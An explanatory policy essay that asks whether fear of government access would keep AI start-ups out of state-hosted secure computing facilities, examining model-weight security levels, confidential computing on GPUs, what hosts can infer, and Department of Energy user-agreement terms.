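# Would fear of government access keep AI developers out of state-hosted computing facilities?

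## What would a state host hold, and what do its tenants fear?

In state-hosted AI computing, private developers use computers that a government owns or runs, directly or through a contractor. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Few small companies own that many, so they rent them, and some governments have begun to help them pay. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls such schemes "public compute", a term that covers providing hardware, vouchers for private cloud services and direct access to state supercomputers. Nagar and Eaves (2025) describe CalCompute, a proposed Californian computing reserve for start-ups and researchers, and similar proposals in New York and the United Kingdom.

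Those schemes deal with price, while other proposals deal with theft. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the American think tank IFP, Nevo argues that American developers will not on their own protect their models against the most capable foreign states, because much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people and a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that do not. Nevo therefore proposes data centres that the government would own and run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

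Together, the two ideas would give a small developer protection it cannot afford on its own against thieves working for a foreign state. A government would offer it space in a secure government facility at a price a start-up can pay. (Nevo had the leading laboratories in mind; the low price comes from the public-compute schemes.) The developer would become a tenant and the government its state host, and the tenant would have to trust the host with everything it put on the machines. Whether start-ups and foreign-owned firms would turn down the offer for fear of the host depends largely on what the host would hold.

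### What lies on the machines

During a training run, computers feed a model batches of text, images or other data and, after each batch, adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model, called the model weights. Software saves a copy of the weights, or checkpoint, at regular intervals so that a failed chip does not waste the whole run. The storage therefore accumulates successively better versions of the model.

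Anyone who copies a checkpoint can run the model, so a rival that steals one gets a product that someone else paid to train. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the reported training costs of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, and the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

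An intelligence agency would have a different use for the weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that security agencies need weights they can inspect and control, because otherwise they depend on a vendor who may interrupt the service, and they cannot verify how the model will behave in an operation. The paper recommends openly published models, so it does not support seizing a developer's weights. But it does describe a motive the host's own government would have for doing so, and that motive has little to do with ordinary espionage.

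None of this matters much to some tenants, such as a start-up that plans to release its weights or has lightly adapted a model somebody else released. As RAND points out, guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published it.

A developer may have more to lose in its code and experiment logs than in its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, compare stolen weights with stolen methods. Weights give the thief a working system at once, while a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model. Anyone who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each later one much more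 useful. Such methods are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A host could learn some methods from a conversation or a glance at a screen, without copying terabytes of data.

A developer's code, logs, progress reports and requests for computing time together show what it is working on and what it plans to do next. A log of failed experiments would also spare a competitor from repeating them. For a small firm whose main asset is one good idea, these records may be the most sensitive material the facility holds.

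Training data are usually less sensitive, because developers scrape much of them from public sources or buy them from dealers. Collections that nobody else has, such as a hospital's records, are exceptions. Someone who can alter the training data can also plant a hidden flaw in the model. If the tenant serves its customers from the same machines, the host also holds their questions and documents. An agency may want those more than the model, and the tenant could lose its customers over government access.

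A facility that only runs finished models holds less of this material. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for one that it says could be built today with proven technology. The design allows little connectivity, restricts physical access and keeps the software fixed. The paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A start-up that changes its training code daily could not work there. It needs a training facility, where the host holds its research record as well as the product.

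### What protection at the top level demands

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale people now use to discuss such protection. Its five levels are defined by the attackers a system can probably keep out: amateurs at Security Level 1 (SL1), opportunistic professionals at SL2, criminal syndicates and disloyal employees at SL3, and most standard operations by leading state hackers at SL4. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. At the time, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

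*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements for the top level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and up to $1 billion, and calls for a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights sit in enclaves, each inside a single building. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and the bandwidth of its outgoing line is physically limited to a level too low for a thief to extract the weights. The rooms follow American construction rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and, where safety codes permit, no windows. Only people in the highest of five clearance tiers may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

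This kind of protection requires staff to inspect a lot of data. Under the draft, they hold all outside data, including training sets, prompts and code, in a staging area and screen it for sabotage, and human reviewers examine what the automatic filters flag. The developer's own organisation does this work, and its own security chief accredits the building. If the developer moves into a state facility, somebody has to decide who does the screening. If the host does it, its staff will read parts of the tenant's data and code as part of their job.

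Experts disagree about how much of this protection a tenant needs. RAND interviewed 32 of them, and their views on the upper levels ranged from thinking SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence of safety, because a competent thief may leave no trace and victims have reasons to keep quiet. But a start-up would be weighing a threat with no confirmed public example against the visible presence of a state landlord.

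Even so, the list of requirements explains why people turn to governments. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate that AI laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies. (Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to laboratories and governments, and they disclose this interest.) The task force behind the SL5 draft is more hopeful, aiming for 2028 or 2029, but Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without the state.

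Even a company that can afford concrete and guards cannot run a classified site on its own authority or conduct counterintelligence, and it lacks the secret reports on foreign hackers that governments hold. Gekker and colleagues see the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories, which already guard nuclear material, as the natural place to start. IFP (2025) described the industry's underspending on security as a market failure that government can help to correct. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI laboratories as its own responsibility and stop leaving it to business judgement.

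Nevo would have the Department of Defense provide physical security for the sites and the intelligence agencies handle counterintelligence. The organizations protecting the sites would therefore include the agencies that tenants worried about government access fear.

### Host, customer and regulator

States also deal with AI developers in ways other than hosting them, and fears about those dealings often get confused with fears about hosting. For example, a state can be a customer. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that two companies will run an AI cloud for American intelligence and defence agencies in data centres accredited for secret work. This arrangement is the reverse of state hosting, because the state's secrets are kept on a private firm's machines.

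A state can also regulate developers without hosting them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a regime in which a US agency would register high-risk models, inspect their developers and test their defences by trying to break in. A separate scheme in the paper would bind only developers who want to sell to the federal government. Inspectors may see a lot during a visit, but the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents from a private firm. A state that hands out vouchers for private clouds is not a host either, because it pays for the computing but does not run the machines.

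### Four routes to the tenant's property

A state host could reach what the tenant has stored by four routes, and they call for different defences.

Operator access is what people can see or copy because they run the machines. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, worry that when Chinese and American companies rent space in the same building, one tenant could plant a spying device near another's servers or alter the hardware. The operator's own staff are even better placed to spy, since they have the keys to the building and usually administrators' rights on the machines. Engineers hope to block this access with confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory during processing.

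Contractual access is what the tenant agrees to let the host see or use, and security testing is a likely example. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out mock attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, in some cases with an insider's credentials. A tenant that agreed to such tests would be allowing these agencies to try to reach its model weights. The tests are meant to improve security, and the tenant would probably learn a lot from them, but it would have to trust the testers not to keep anything they obtained.

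Compelled access means that a state uses the law to order a company, or its host, to hand something over. The best-known case is the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from providers within their jurisdiction even when the servers are abroad. Covert access means that a state takes something in secret, regardless of the contract. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The figure is old and does not concern AI developers, but it shows that such operations were routine well before model weights were worth stealing.

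### When fear would keep a tenant away

The claim that fear of the state deters tenants bundles together four premises:

1. The state could gain access to the tenant's weights, data or research direction.
2. Firms believe that it would.
3. The loss they expect from this exceeds what they gain in price and in security against other thieves.
4. They have a better alternative.

A firm's behaviour depends only on the last three premises, because a developer that wrongly believes the host can read its files will stay away just as surely as one that is right. The first premise determines the remedy. If access is possible, the host has to change the building, the contract or the law; otherwise, it has to convince people that access is impossible.

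The third premise hides a trap. A firm that stays out of the state's facility does not thereby escape the state, which can still serve it with orders or hack it wherever its computers are. The quantity that matters is the added exposure: the rise in the chance of harmful state access that hosting causes, beyond what the state could do anyway. Write *s* for the chance of such access if the firm moves in and *s₀* for the chance if it stays out. Let *L* be the loss it would suffer, *M* the money it saves by moving, *t₀ − t* the fall in the chance that somebody else steals its work, and *T* the loss from such a theft. Then the firm has reason to refuse when

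(*s* − *s₀*) × *L* > *M* + (*t₀* − *t*) × *T*.

Some invented figures show how subtracting the risk of state access that a firm already faces outside the facility can change its decision. Suppose that outside theft and harmful state access would each cost the firm $200 million. Moving into the facility saves $10 million in rent and cuts the risk of outside theft from 10% to 4%, which is worth another $12 million, for a total gain of $22 million. The chance of harmful state access is 15% inside the facility and 12% outside. A manager who looks only at the 15% expects to lose $30 million and declines. But the move adds only 3 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $6 million, so on these figures the firm should accept.

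State hosting adds much more exposure through some routes than others. It gives the state operator access that it did not have before, along with any access the contract grants. Governments can already compel access or obtain it covertly, but hosting can make both easier. An order may go to the host without the tenant hearing of it, and an agency with colleagues inside the building has less need to break in. Moving may add little risk for a firm whose current cloud provider already answers to the same government, but a great deal for one whose machines are now beyond that government's reach.

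The fourth premise can fail if tenants have no alternative. Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. If a government made SL5 compulsory for some class of models, a start-up that could not build its own facility might find that the state facility was the only affordable place to work lawfully. It might move in despite being just as afraid of the host, so a full facility would be poor evidence that its tenants trusted the state.

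## What can the people who run the machines see, and can encryption stop them?

How much a state host's staff could read through operator access depends on where the weights are at the time and who holds the encryption keys.

### From the disk to the accelerator

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, fills a 140-gigabyte file. Before the model can run, this file has to move from a storage server, over the building's network, into the main memory of the computer that will run it. It then passes over an internal link into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. During training, the accelerators constantly exchange results, and every new checkpoint travels back along the same path to storage.

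In an ordinary data centre, the operator's staff can get at the weights in storage, on the network and in memory. A storage administrator can copy the file, a technician who replaces a failed drive can take the data on it, and network staff can copy traffic. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into virtual machines for several customers, can read the memory of all of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) adds that the weights could also be read by the host's operating system, anyone with physical access and even another tenant with enough privileges. The same people could read customers' questions and the model's answers. A tenant can avoid the hypervisor by renting the whole machine, known as bare metal, but the operator still controls the cables and physical access to the machine.

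A thief who copies an accelerator's memory can work out the model's structure from the raw contents, even without a record of what lies where. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that this is possible because common software places the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in the same order each time. They consider inference (running a finished model) more exposed than training, partly because developers usually train on clusters they control tightly. A tenant in a state facility cannot rely on that control, since the host manages the cluster.

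### Ordinary encryption and where it stops

Data centres commonly encrypt files on the disk (encryption at rest) and traffic on the network (encryption in transit), so a thief who steals a drive or taps a cable cannot read the data. Neither measure stops an operator who holds the keys from reading it. Some cloud providers therefore let tenants keep their keys in a device or service the tenants control. The provider's system must request the key before opening the files, and the tenant can refuse. This does a good deal to protect stored material, because the provider cannot read old checkpoints, backups or discarded drives once the tenant has left and withdrawn its key.

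All three measures fail once the work begins. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow to train a large model. The machine must therefore obtain the key, decrypt the weights and keep a readable copy in memory while it works, which for a training run means continuously for weeks. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) that a malicious host could inspect that memory or tamper with it.

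### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is an attempt to close this gap. Patidar and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Intel and the cloud company Manifold Labs, describe a system for an extreme case, in which customers' work runs on machines that belong to anonymous strangers. It works as follows:

1. Manifold prepares a virtual machine and encrypts its disk with a random key made for that machine alone. It also calculates the fingerprint, a short code derived from the software, that a correct start-up will produce. It lodges the key and the fingerprint with a key broker, a server that releases keys only on set conditions.
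2. The owner of the hardware starts the virtual machine. As the start-up software loads, the processor records its fingerprint in special registers. This is the measured start-up.
3. Before the operating system has fully loaded, a small program sends the broker a signed report of these measurements, and Intel's verification service checks it. This is attestation.
4. If the fingerprint matches the expected one, the broker releases the key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. If anybody has changed the start-up software, the fingerprints differ and the disk stays locked.
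5. From the start, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. About every 72 minutes the machine has to attest again, with a fresh random number in the report so that nobody can replay an old one.

The accelerators need similar protection. NVIDIA, the leading maker, describes a chain of trust that consists of a measured start-up, then a secure connection to the software inside the protected virtual machine, and finally a signed attestation report that the user can check before continuing. The hardware then encrypts data on the link between processor and accelerator and, on recent models, on the links between accelerators. In Manifold's system, NVIDIA's report is included in Intel's, so one check covers both.

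If the tenant runs the key broker, the host never receives a key. The procedure still protects the tenant from outsiders when the host runs the broker, but it doesn't protect the tenant from the host.

Attestation is also easy to overrate. An attestation report shows only that a genuine chip has started a known set of software. If that software has a flaw, the software still passes the check. NVIDIA claims more than this when it writes of hardware that "mathematically proves the enclave is secure", an enclave being the protected area.

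Published descriptions disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the accelerator's own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they are. According to Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, the hardware only blocks unauthorised access and leaves the values in memory unencrypted. Jain and colleagues agree, adding that encrypting this memory would slow down every step of the calculation. Yin and Wang's measurements also fit this account, since the basic operation of multiplying tables of numbers ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode on NVIDIA's B300 accelerator. Blocking access is enough to protect the weights from software, but Jain and colleagues warn that someone who can work on the chip itself could still recover them in readable form.

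### What the protection costs

Measured slowdowns for inference range from about 1% to about 40%. The arithmetic hardly slows down, so the loss comes from moving data. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode, transfers between the processor and an accelerator happen one at a time, and each adds a fixed delay. This badly slows standard software, whose designers assumed that many small transfers could run at once while the accelerator was calculating.

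Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured speed losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 chip, with smaller losses for larger batches of work. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% on the newer B300, although changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss in one of their main tests. Asad and Grunseid found losses of 30–40% with standard software on the B200 and 1–3% after tuning it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that protected inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed. The most favourable figures come from companies with an interest in the technology, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for a firm called Confidential.ai. But tuning is a convincing explanation for the spread, and it implies that a start-up without a specialist engineer should expect losses closer to the high figures than the low ones.

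Protection slows training more, because the accelerators exchange so much data. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated that protection made training on four accelerators 8.7 times slower on average. For GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, the slowdown was almost 42-fold, and still threefold after they bundled the exchanges into larger packets. They had to imitate the protection with their own encryption routines, because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary drivers. Asad and Grunseid later tested real hardware, a server with eight B200s, and found that each training step took only 10–13% longer, or 24% longer with a less precise number format that normally saves time. The two studies split the work among the chips differently, so their results are not directly comparable, but the later one is the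 better guide to current products. A 13% slowdown adds about four days to a month-long run.

A large training run needs hundreds of such servers, and none of these studies measured training across more than one. The slowdown is likely to be greater across servers, because accelerators in different servers normally exchange data through a direct path that bypasses the processors. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this path, so the data must pass through the processors at both ends. In their tests the encrypted link between a processor and an accelerator carried about 10 gigabytes a second, whereas Yin and Wang recorded 510 gigabytes a second between two accelerators inside one protected server. If each accelerator had to send 20 gigabytes to other servers at every training step, that would take 0.04 seconds at the higher speed and two seconds at the lower one. Asad and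 Grunseid's steps lasted about 16 seconds for a model of 41 billion weights, so two extra seconds would add an eighth, on top of the slowdown inside each server, unless the software could do other work during the transfer.

New hardware should reduce the problem. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, encrypts every link inside the rack, while the previous generation protected groups of up to eight accelerators. An emerging standard would also let accelerators and network cards join the protected area directly, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it in June 2026. Until products support the standard, a developer that needs thousands of chips would be relying on a configuration with no published results.

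Besides reducing speed, confidential mode switches off the tools developers use to find out why their code is slow. It does this because those tools record in detail what an accelerator is doing and could leak protected data.

### When the operator is a government

Developers may fear the operator of a private facility as well as a state one. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading models run sensitive work on dedicated machines in other companies' data centres, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promotes it as a way for these developers to expand onto infrastructure around the world. The product addresses a commercial problem, where the cloud company wants to keep its customers' trust and the likely attacker is a hacker or a dishonest employee rather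 than a government that wants a tenant's model weights.

A state that hosts the machines controls the building. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat the confidential-computing products now on the market. The manufacturers say such attacks fall outside their threat model, the set of attackers against whom they promise protection. NVIDIA's design accounts for someone tapping the links between chips, as Lee and colleagues describe, but it assumes that the chips themselves are safe. This is reasonable for a commercial cloud, where guards and cameras deal with intruders, but in a state facility the guards work for the state that the tenant is worried about. Thiergart and colleagues treat the exclusion of physical attacks as one of the gaps between today's accelerators and SL5. To reach SL5, they want tamper protection around every part of a chip that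 handles readable data, which they say takes manufacturers years to develop.

A government may also have influence over the suppliers. An accelerator accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed, and the other protections depend on that firmware. Someone who could get a false version signed, or alter the chip during manufacture, could bypass those protections. Intel and NVIDIA are American companies, and the United States has legal powers to demand help from companies, although how far those powers reach is a separate question. In a British or French facility, attestation would rely on chip makers that the host government does not control. This makes it more convincing as a protection against the host, but it does not reassure a tenant that fears access by the US government. In an American facility, the host and the chip makers both answer to the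 US government.

SL5 makes this harder still because it requires a building with no outside connection. Patidar and colleagues' machines contact a key broker and Intel's verification service over the internet, which would be impossible there. The tenant would instead have to install its own key server inside, in a room that the host guards, and check the chip makers' signatures there without an online service.

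Attestation cannot stop a host from requiring a monitoring program inside the tenant's virtual machine. It can prevent the host from secretly adding one to the start-up software, because the fingerprint would change and the tenant's broker would withhold the key. The tenant at least finds out and can leave. Encrypted memory offers no protection against a monitoring program the tenant accepts, so monitoring notices of the kind found on government systems matter as much as the hardware. Attestation also doesn't cover everything the host runs. Yin and Wang point out that on the B300 the host operates the program that connects accelerators to one another, and that a tenant cannot verify that program or the routes it sets up.

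Some software defences also work without special hardware. Jain and colleagues scatter the weights across the accelerator's memory, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble, with almost no loss of speed. They say that this only makes theft harder, and that it fails against an attacker who controls the host operating system or the firmware, and a state host might well control both.

Confidential computing would help most against curious administrators, careless contractors or an official who wants a quick look. Such people could otherwise copy the weights without touching the hardware. With confidential computing in place and the tenant holding the keys, the state would probably have to mount a deliberate operation involving the hardware, a supplier or an undiscovered flaw. This reduces the added exposure from hosting but doesn't remove it, because the state still has physical access to the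 machines. Specialists also seem to regard the work as unfinished, since the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority in AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as the eighth.

### Catching insiders without reading the research

SL5 also creates a conflict that better chips would not resolve. To catch a disloyal employee, a security team wants logs of who opened which file, what code ran and how much data left the building. The host may need those logs to notice one of the tenant's engineers stealing the model, but reading them would also reveal the tenant's research direction.

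Thiergart and colleagues call for a lot of this monitoring. Under their draft, staff would analyse traffic patterns, keep samples of suspicious data for study, and watch people more closely the nearer they get to the weights. Employees in the upper tiers would have to report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and nobody could write code interactively next to the weights. When a company monitors its own staff this way, the information stays in the company, but a state host that did it for its tenants would build up a detailed picture of several competing firms and their employees.

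Fortunately, some of the safeguards work without anyone reading the tenant's material. The limit on outgoing bandwidth is the best example, since it applies to every byte, whatever it contains. The duties could therefore go to different parties, for instance like this:

| Safeguard in the SL5 draft | Does it require reading the tenant's work? | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locked entrances and shielding | No | Host |
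| Two people present in the secure rooms | No, but they have physical access | One from the host, one from the tenant |
| Cap on outgoing data | No | Host |
| Screening of incoming data | Yes | Tenant, or an auditor that both accept |
| Testing and signing of code | Yes | Tenant |
| Monitoring of people who handle weights | Partly, through their activity logs | Each side for its own staff |

A tenant could also get some protection against the physical access that chip makers don't claim to protect against by having an employee in the room whenever the host's technicians open a server. This would not help if the government were willing to send the employee away.

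Keys can be split as well. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on weights, and suggest enforcing this with split knowledge, so that neither person has the complete key. A simple way to split a key *K*, which is a string of ones and zeros, is to generate a random string *R* of the same length. One party keeps *R*, and the other keeps *K* ⊕ *R*, which has a one wherever *K* and *R* differ and a zero wherever they agree. Either piece alone is indistinguishable from noise, but applying the same operation to the two pieces gives back *K*. In the draft, the two people belong to one organisation, but a tenant and host could each hold a piece of the key to the stored checkpoints, so that neither could open them alone.

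Under that arrangement, the host could lock the tenant out of its own model by withholding its piece of the key. It might be better for the tenant to hold the whole decryption key and for the host to control outgoing data, so that large files leave only with the host's approval. A thief on the tenant's staff could then read the weights but not get them out, while a thief on the host's staff could remove the encrypted file but not read it. This protection ends when the tenant's key is loaded into a running machine, because the host could then try to attack the hardware.

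Small firms would struggle with their share of these duties. A start-up of ten people can hardly review all its code to SL5 standards, screen its data and keep someone on call for the server rooms. It could pay an independent auditor, which would reduce the savings that drew it to the facility, or it could let the host do the work and accept that the host would see its code and data.

### What encryption leaves visible

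Even with perfect confidential computing, the host would know how large each job is and when it starts and stops, because the host launches the virtual machines and assigns accelerators to them (on the B300, in groups of one, two, four or eight). If a tenant that has been running short tests on eight accelerators asks for a thousand for a month, the host can guess that one of the tests worked.

The host can also get a fair idea of what class of model the tenant is building. In Asad and Grunseid's training tests, each accelerator performed roughly 550 trillion operations a second, so a thousand of them running for 30 days would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. File sizes may reveal more. Encryption normally leaves a file about the same length, so a host that sees 140 gigabytes of encrypted weights and guesses that each takes two bytes would estimate 70 billion weights. A checkpoint often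 contains other data too, which makes the estimate less certain. The host can also tell from regular bursts of writing to the disk that a training run is under way and how often it saves its progress.

Power use is harder to interpret. Asad and Grunseid found that accelerators drew less power in confidential training because they spent more time waiting for data, which shows that consumption follows what the chips are doing. A host that meters each rack could probably tell a steady training run from the uneven demand of customers asking questions. Neither they nor Yin and Wang tested how much more a host could infer. The SL5 draft includes power conditioning to stop outsiders from learning anything from the supply lines, but this doesn't protect against the host, whose meters are on the inside.

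A tenant could hide some of this by padding its files, renting the same number of accelerators all year and running meaningless work on them whenever it had nothing to train, but it would have to pay for all the computing time.

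## What do public computing centres' own terms let the state see and use?

Most public computing centres ask users to agree in advance that staff may read everything, although a host could promise not to read users' files. The US Department of Energy's terms matter most, because Gekker and colleagues see the department and its national laboratories as the natural place to start on SL5 security. A secure facility there would probably adapt the forms the department already uses. The department's lawyers wrote those forms for scientists sharing expensive instruments, and none of the forms mentions model weights.

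### What users accept when they log in

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee runs supercomputers for outside researchers. All its users consent to a standard Department of Energy notice, which appears in OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024). Under this notice, users have "no explicit or implicit expectation of privacy", and officials may intercept, record, copy and inspect anything on the system and disclose it to law enforcement and to officials of other agencies, "both domestic and foreign". The notice leaves these decisions to site or department staff and does not limit their reasons. Users who object must log off. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which houses the facility, shows the same text to people who connect to its network remotely.

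All users, including project leaders from industry, must accept OLCF's computing policy. Under it, the contractor that runs the laboratory may open any file without telling the user and may pass what it learns to investigators. The contractor keeps this right for three years after the user's access ends. Once a user's account closes, OLCF may also transfer the data to other users on "the same or similar project". This rule presumably exists for university groups whose students move on, but a start-up might wonder whether a competitor's project counts as similar.

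OLCF accepts commercial secrets, and its rules for sensitive data cover proprietary code. Users must encrypt files in transit, keep them in designated storage and erase them with approved software within 30 days of no longer needing them. Other projects may run on the same machine at the same time, some with foreign nationals among their users. A tenant can reserve the whole machine, but OLCF then counts all of it against the tenant's allocation. OLCF also warns that nobody can securely delete files from its tape archive, so users should not store sensitive data there long term. These are sensible precautions against other users and outsiders, but they don't protect data from the host, because the first rule requires users to accept the notice.

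The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has even stricter terms. Its appropriate-use policy of January 2019 forbids users from producing proprietary results. Staff monitor the content of all activity, may keep copies of files and network traffic indefinitely, and may share what they gather with the department, the University of California, and domestic and foreign law enforcement.

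Yet NERSC also has a contract for proprietary work, which is hard to reconcile with its policies. Under one clause, the stricter of the contract and the policies applies, which would seem to rule out the work the contract is for. Under another, the contract prevails over any conflicting document. A firm would want NERSC to confirm in writing which clause it follows.

All these terms are permissions and do not show how often anyone looks at users' data. A busy centre has neither the staff nor a reason to read most of what its users store. But a start-up's lawyers and investors will judge the facility by what its terms allow, because they cannot observe what its staff do.

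### The free contract

The Department of Energy offers outside users two standard contracts. Its *User Agreements* page explains that it uses templates to keep access simple and the terms consistent across its sites. A small firm has little room to negotiate, because changing any of the main clauses requires approval from a department contracting officer, and both forms carry a warning in capital letters that asking for changes will probably delay access.

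Under NERSC's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), the user covers its own costs but pays nothing to use the machine. It must submit a description of the planned work before starting, and NERSC may publish the title and scope.

The tenant must then report each invention in writing within six months of conceiving it or first making it work, whichever comes sooner. The tenant may keep the patent, but the government gets a permanent, free licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on the government's behalf. The government also gets march-in rights, which let it require the owner to license the invention to others in certain circumstances. The tenant must also give some preference to American industry.

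The clause on data would harm an AI developer more. It gives the government "Unlimited Rights" in technical data that the tenant first produces or specifically uses in the work, so the government may use, copy or disclose the data for any purpose and allow others to do the same. Technical data include recorded scientific or technical information in any form, which very likely covers a checkpoint.

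The words "specifically used" extend the government's rights to things the tenant made elsewhere. If a start-up uses its own existing training method and recordings in the project, the government gains unlimited rights in both, even if the start-up has clearly marked them as trade secrets. The clause exempts commercially available software and data licensed from third parties, but only if the tenant leaves them unmodified, so a firm that adapts someone else's model could not rely on the exemption.

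The tenant must hand over only the data listed in its proposal, whatever laboratory staff need for their work or safety, and a final report on the project. But the files are already on NERSC's disks, and the department and the laboratory have an "unrestricted right" to inspect all code, files and data to check that the tenant is following the rules. If inspectors found a valuable model, the government would already have the legal right to use it.

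The Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights* for non-proprietary facilities explains the reasoning behind the contract. (In a class waiver, the department gives up patent rights it would otherwise hold over the work of a whole group of users.) The contract is for people who intend to publish and want to advance general knowledge, and the department expects all the data to become public. The department tells laboratories to consider a different agreement if a project grows large or turns towards developing a product.

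### The full-cost contract

A firm with confidential information is supposed to sign NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), which requires it to pay the full cost of its computing with non-federal money. The firm must pay either the whole estimate in advance or a deposit that covers roughly the last four months of work. For a start-up whose jobs cost $200,000 a month, the deposit would be about $800,000, due before work began.

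In exchange the tenant owns what it makes. It can take full title to its inventions, and the government gets neither a general licence nor march-in rights. The tenant may mark its data as proprietary, and the government and the laboratory's contractor may not disclose properly marked data to anyone else. The Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories* sums up the arrangement by saying that users keep their data and inventions "with limited exceptions". For an AI developer, those exceptions could be serious:

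- The ban on disclosure covers only people outside the government and the contractor. It does not prevent one agency from passing marked data to another.
- To mark a document, the tenant must put a notice on its cover and identify each page that contains secrets. This works for a report but makes little sense for a file of 70 billion numbers. The government may also dispute any marking.
- If the tenant leaves technical data on the system when the contract ends, the government gains unlimited rights in them, even if they are proprietary. Backups are exempt. NERSC can end the contract immediately if it decides that the tenant has broken its policies, which could leave no time to remove a checkpoint. A court might refuse to apply the clause so literally, but no start-up would want to be the test case.
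- The tenant still has to report its inventions within six months. If it had found a new training method, it would have to describe the method to a government lawyer.
- The tenant and the laboratory must agree on a "meaningful list" of results and data to release publicly.
- The department and the contractor keep the same unrestricted right of inspection as under the free contract.

A companion Department of Energy waiver with the same title, written for proprietary facilities, contains one more exception, under which a facility's contract may forbid tenants to mark new data as proprietary if the government has a "programmatic need" for greater rights. This need must be described when the department first designates the facility, so tenants would see the restriction before signing. Such a need seems likely to arise at a site built with the intelligence agencies' help to protect strategically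 important models.

The right of inspection is also hard to reconcile with encryption. Neither contract requires tenants to surrender their keys, but the host could argue that it needs them to exercise its right to inspect all files. A state host that offered confidential computing would therefore have to add a term allowing tenants to refuse to hand over their keys without breaching the contract.

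### Subsidy or secrecy

With these two contracts, the department makes users choose between a subsidy and secrecy. SLAC's *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities* (2022), written for users of two X-ray facilities at a laboratory in California, explains that access is free on non-proprietary terms and charged at full cost on proprietary ones. SLAC also says that, under the free version, the government may use its licence only for research and not commercially. NERSC's contract contains no such restriction. Its licence covers any use on behalf of the United States and its data clause covers any purpose, so a tenant should rely on the contract rather than on SLAC's reassurance.

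Neither contract offers both a low price and strong secrecy, the combination that would attract start-ups to a secure state facility. The full-cost price isn't subsidised, though it might still be lower than a private cloud company's because the laboratory does not need to make a profit. A start-up that moved from the free contract to the full-cost one would reduce the risk of the state using its work but lose most of the saving.

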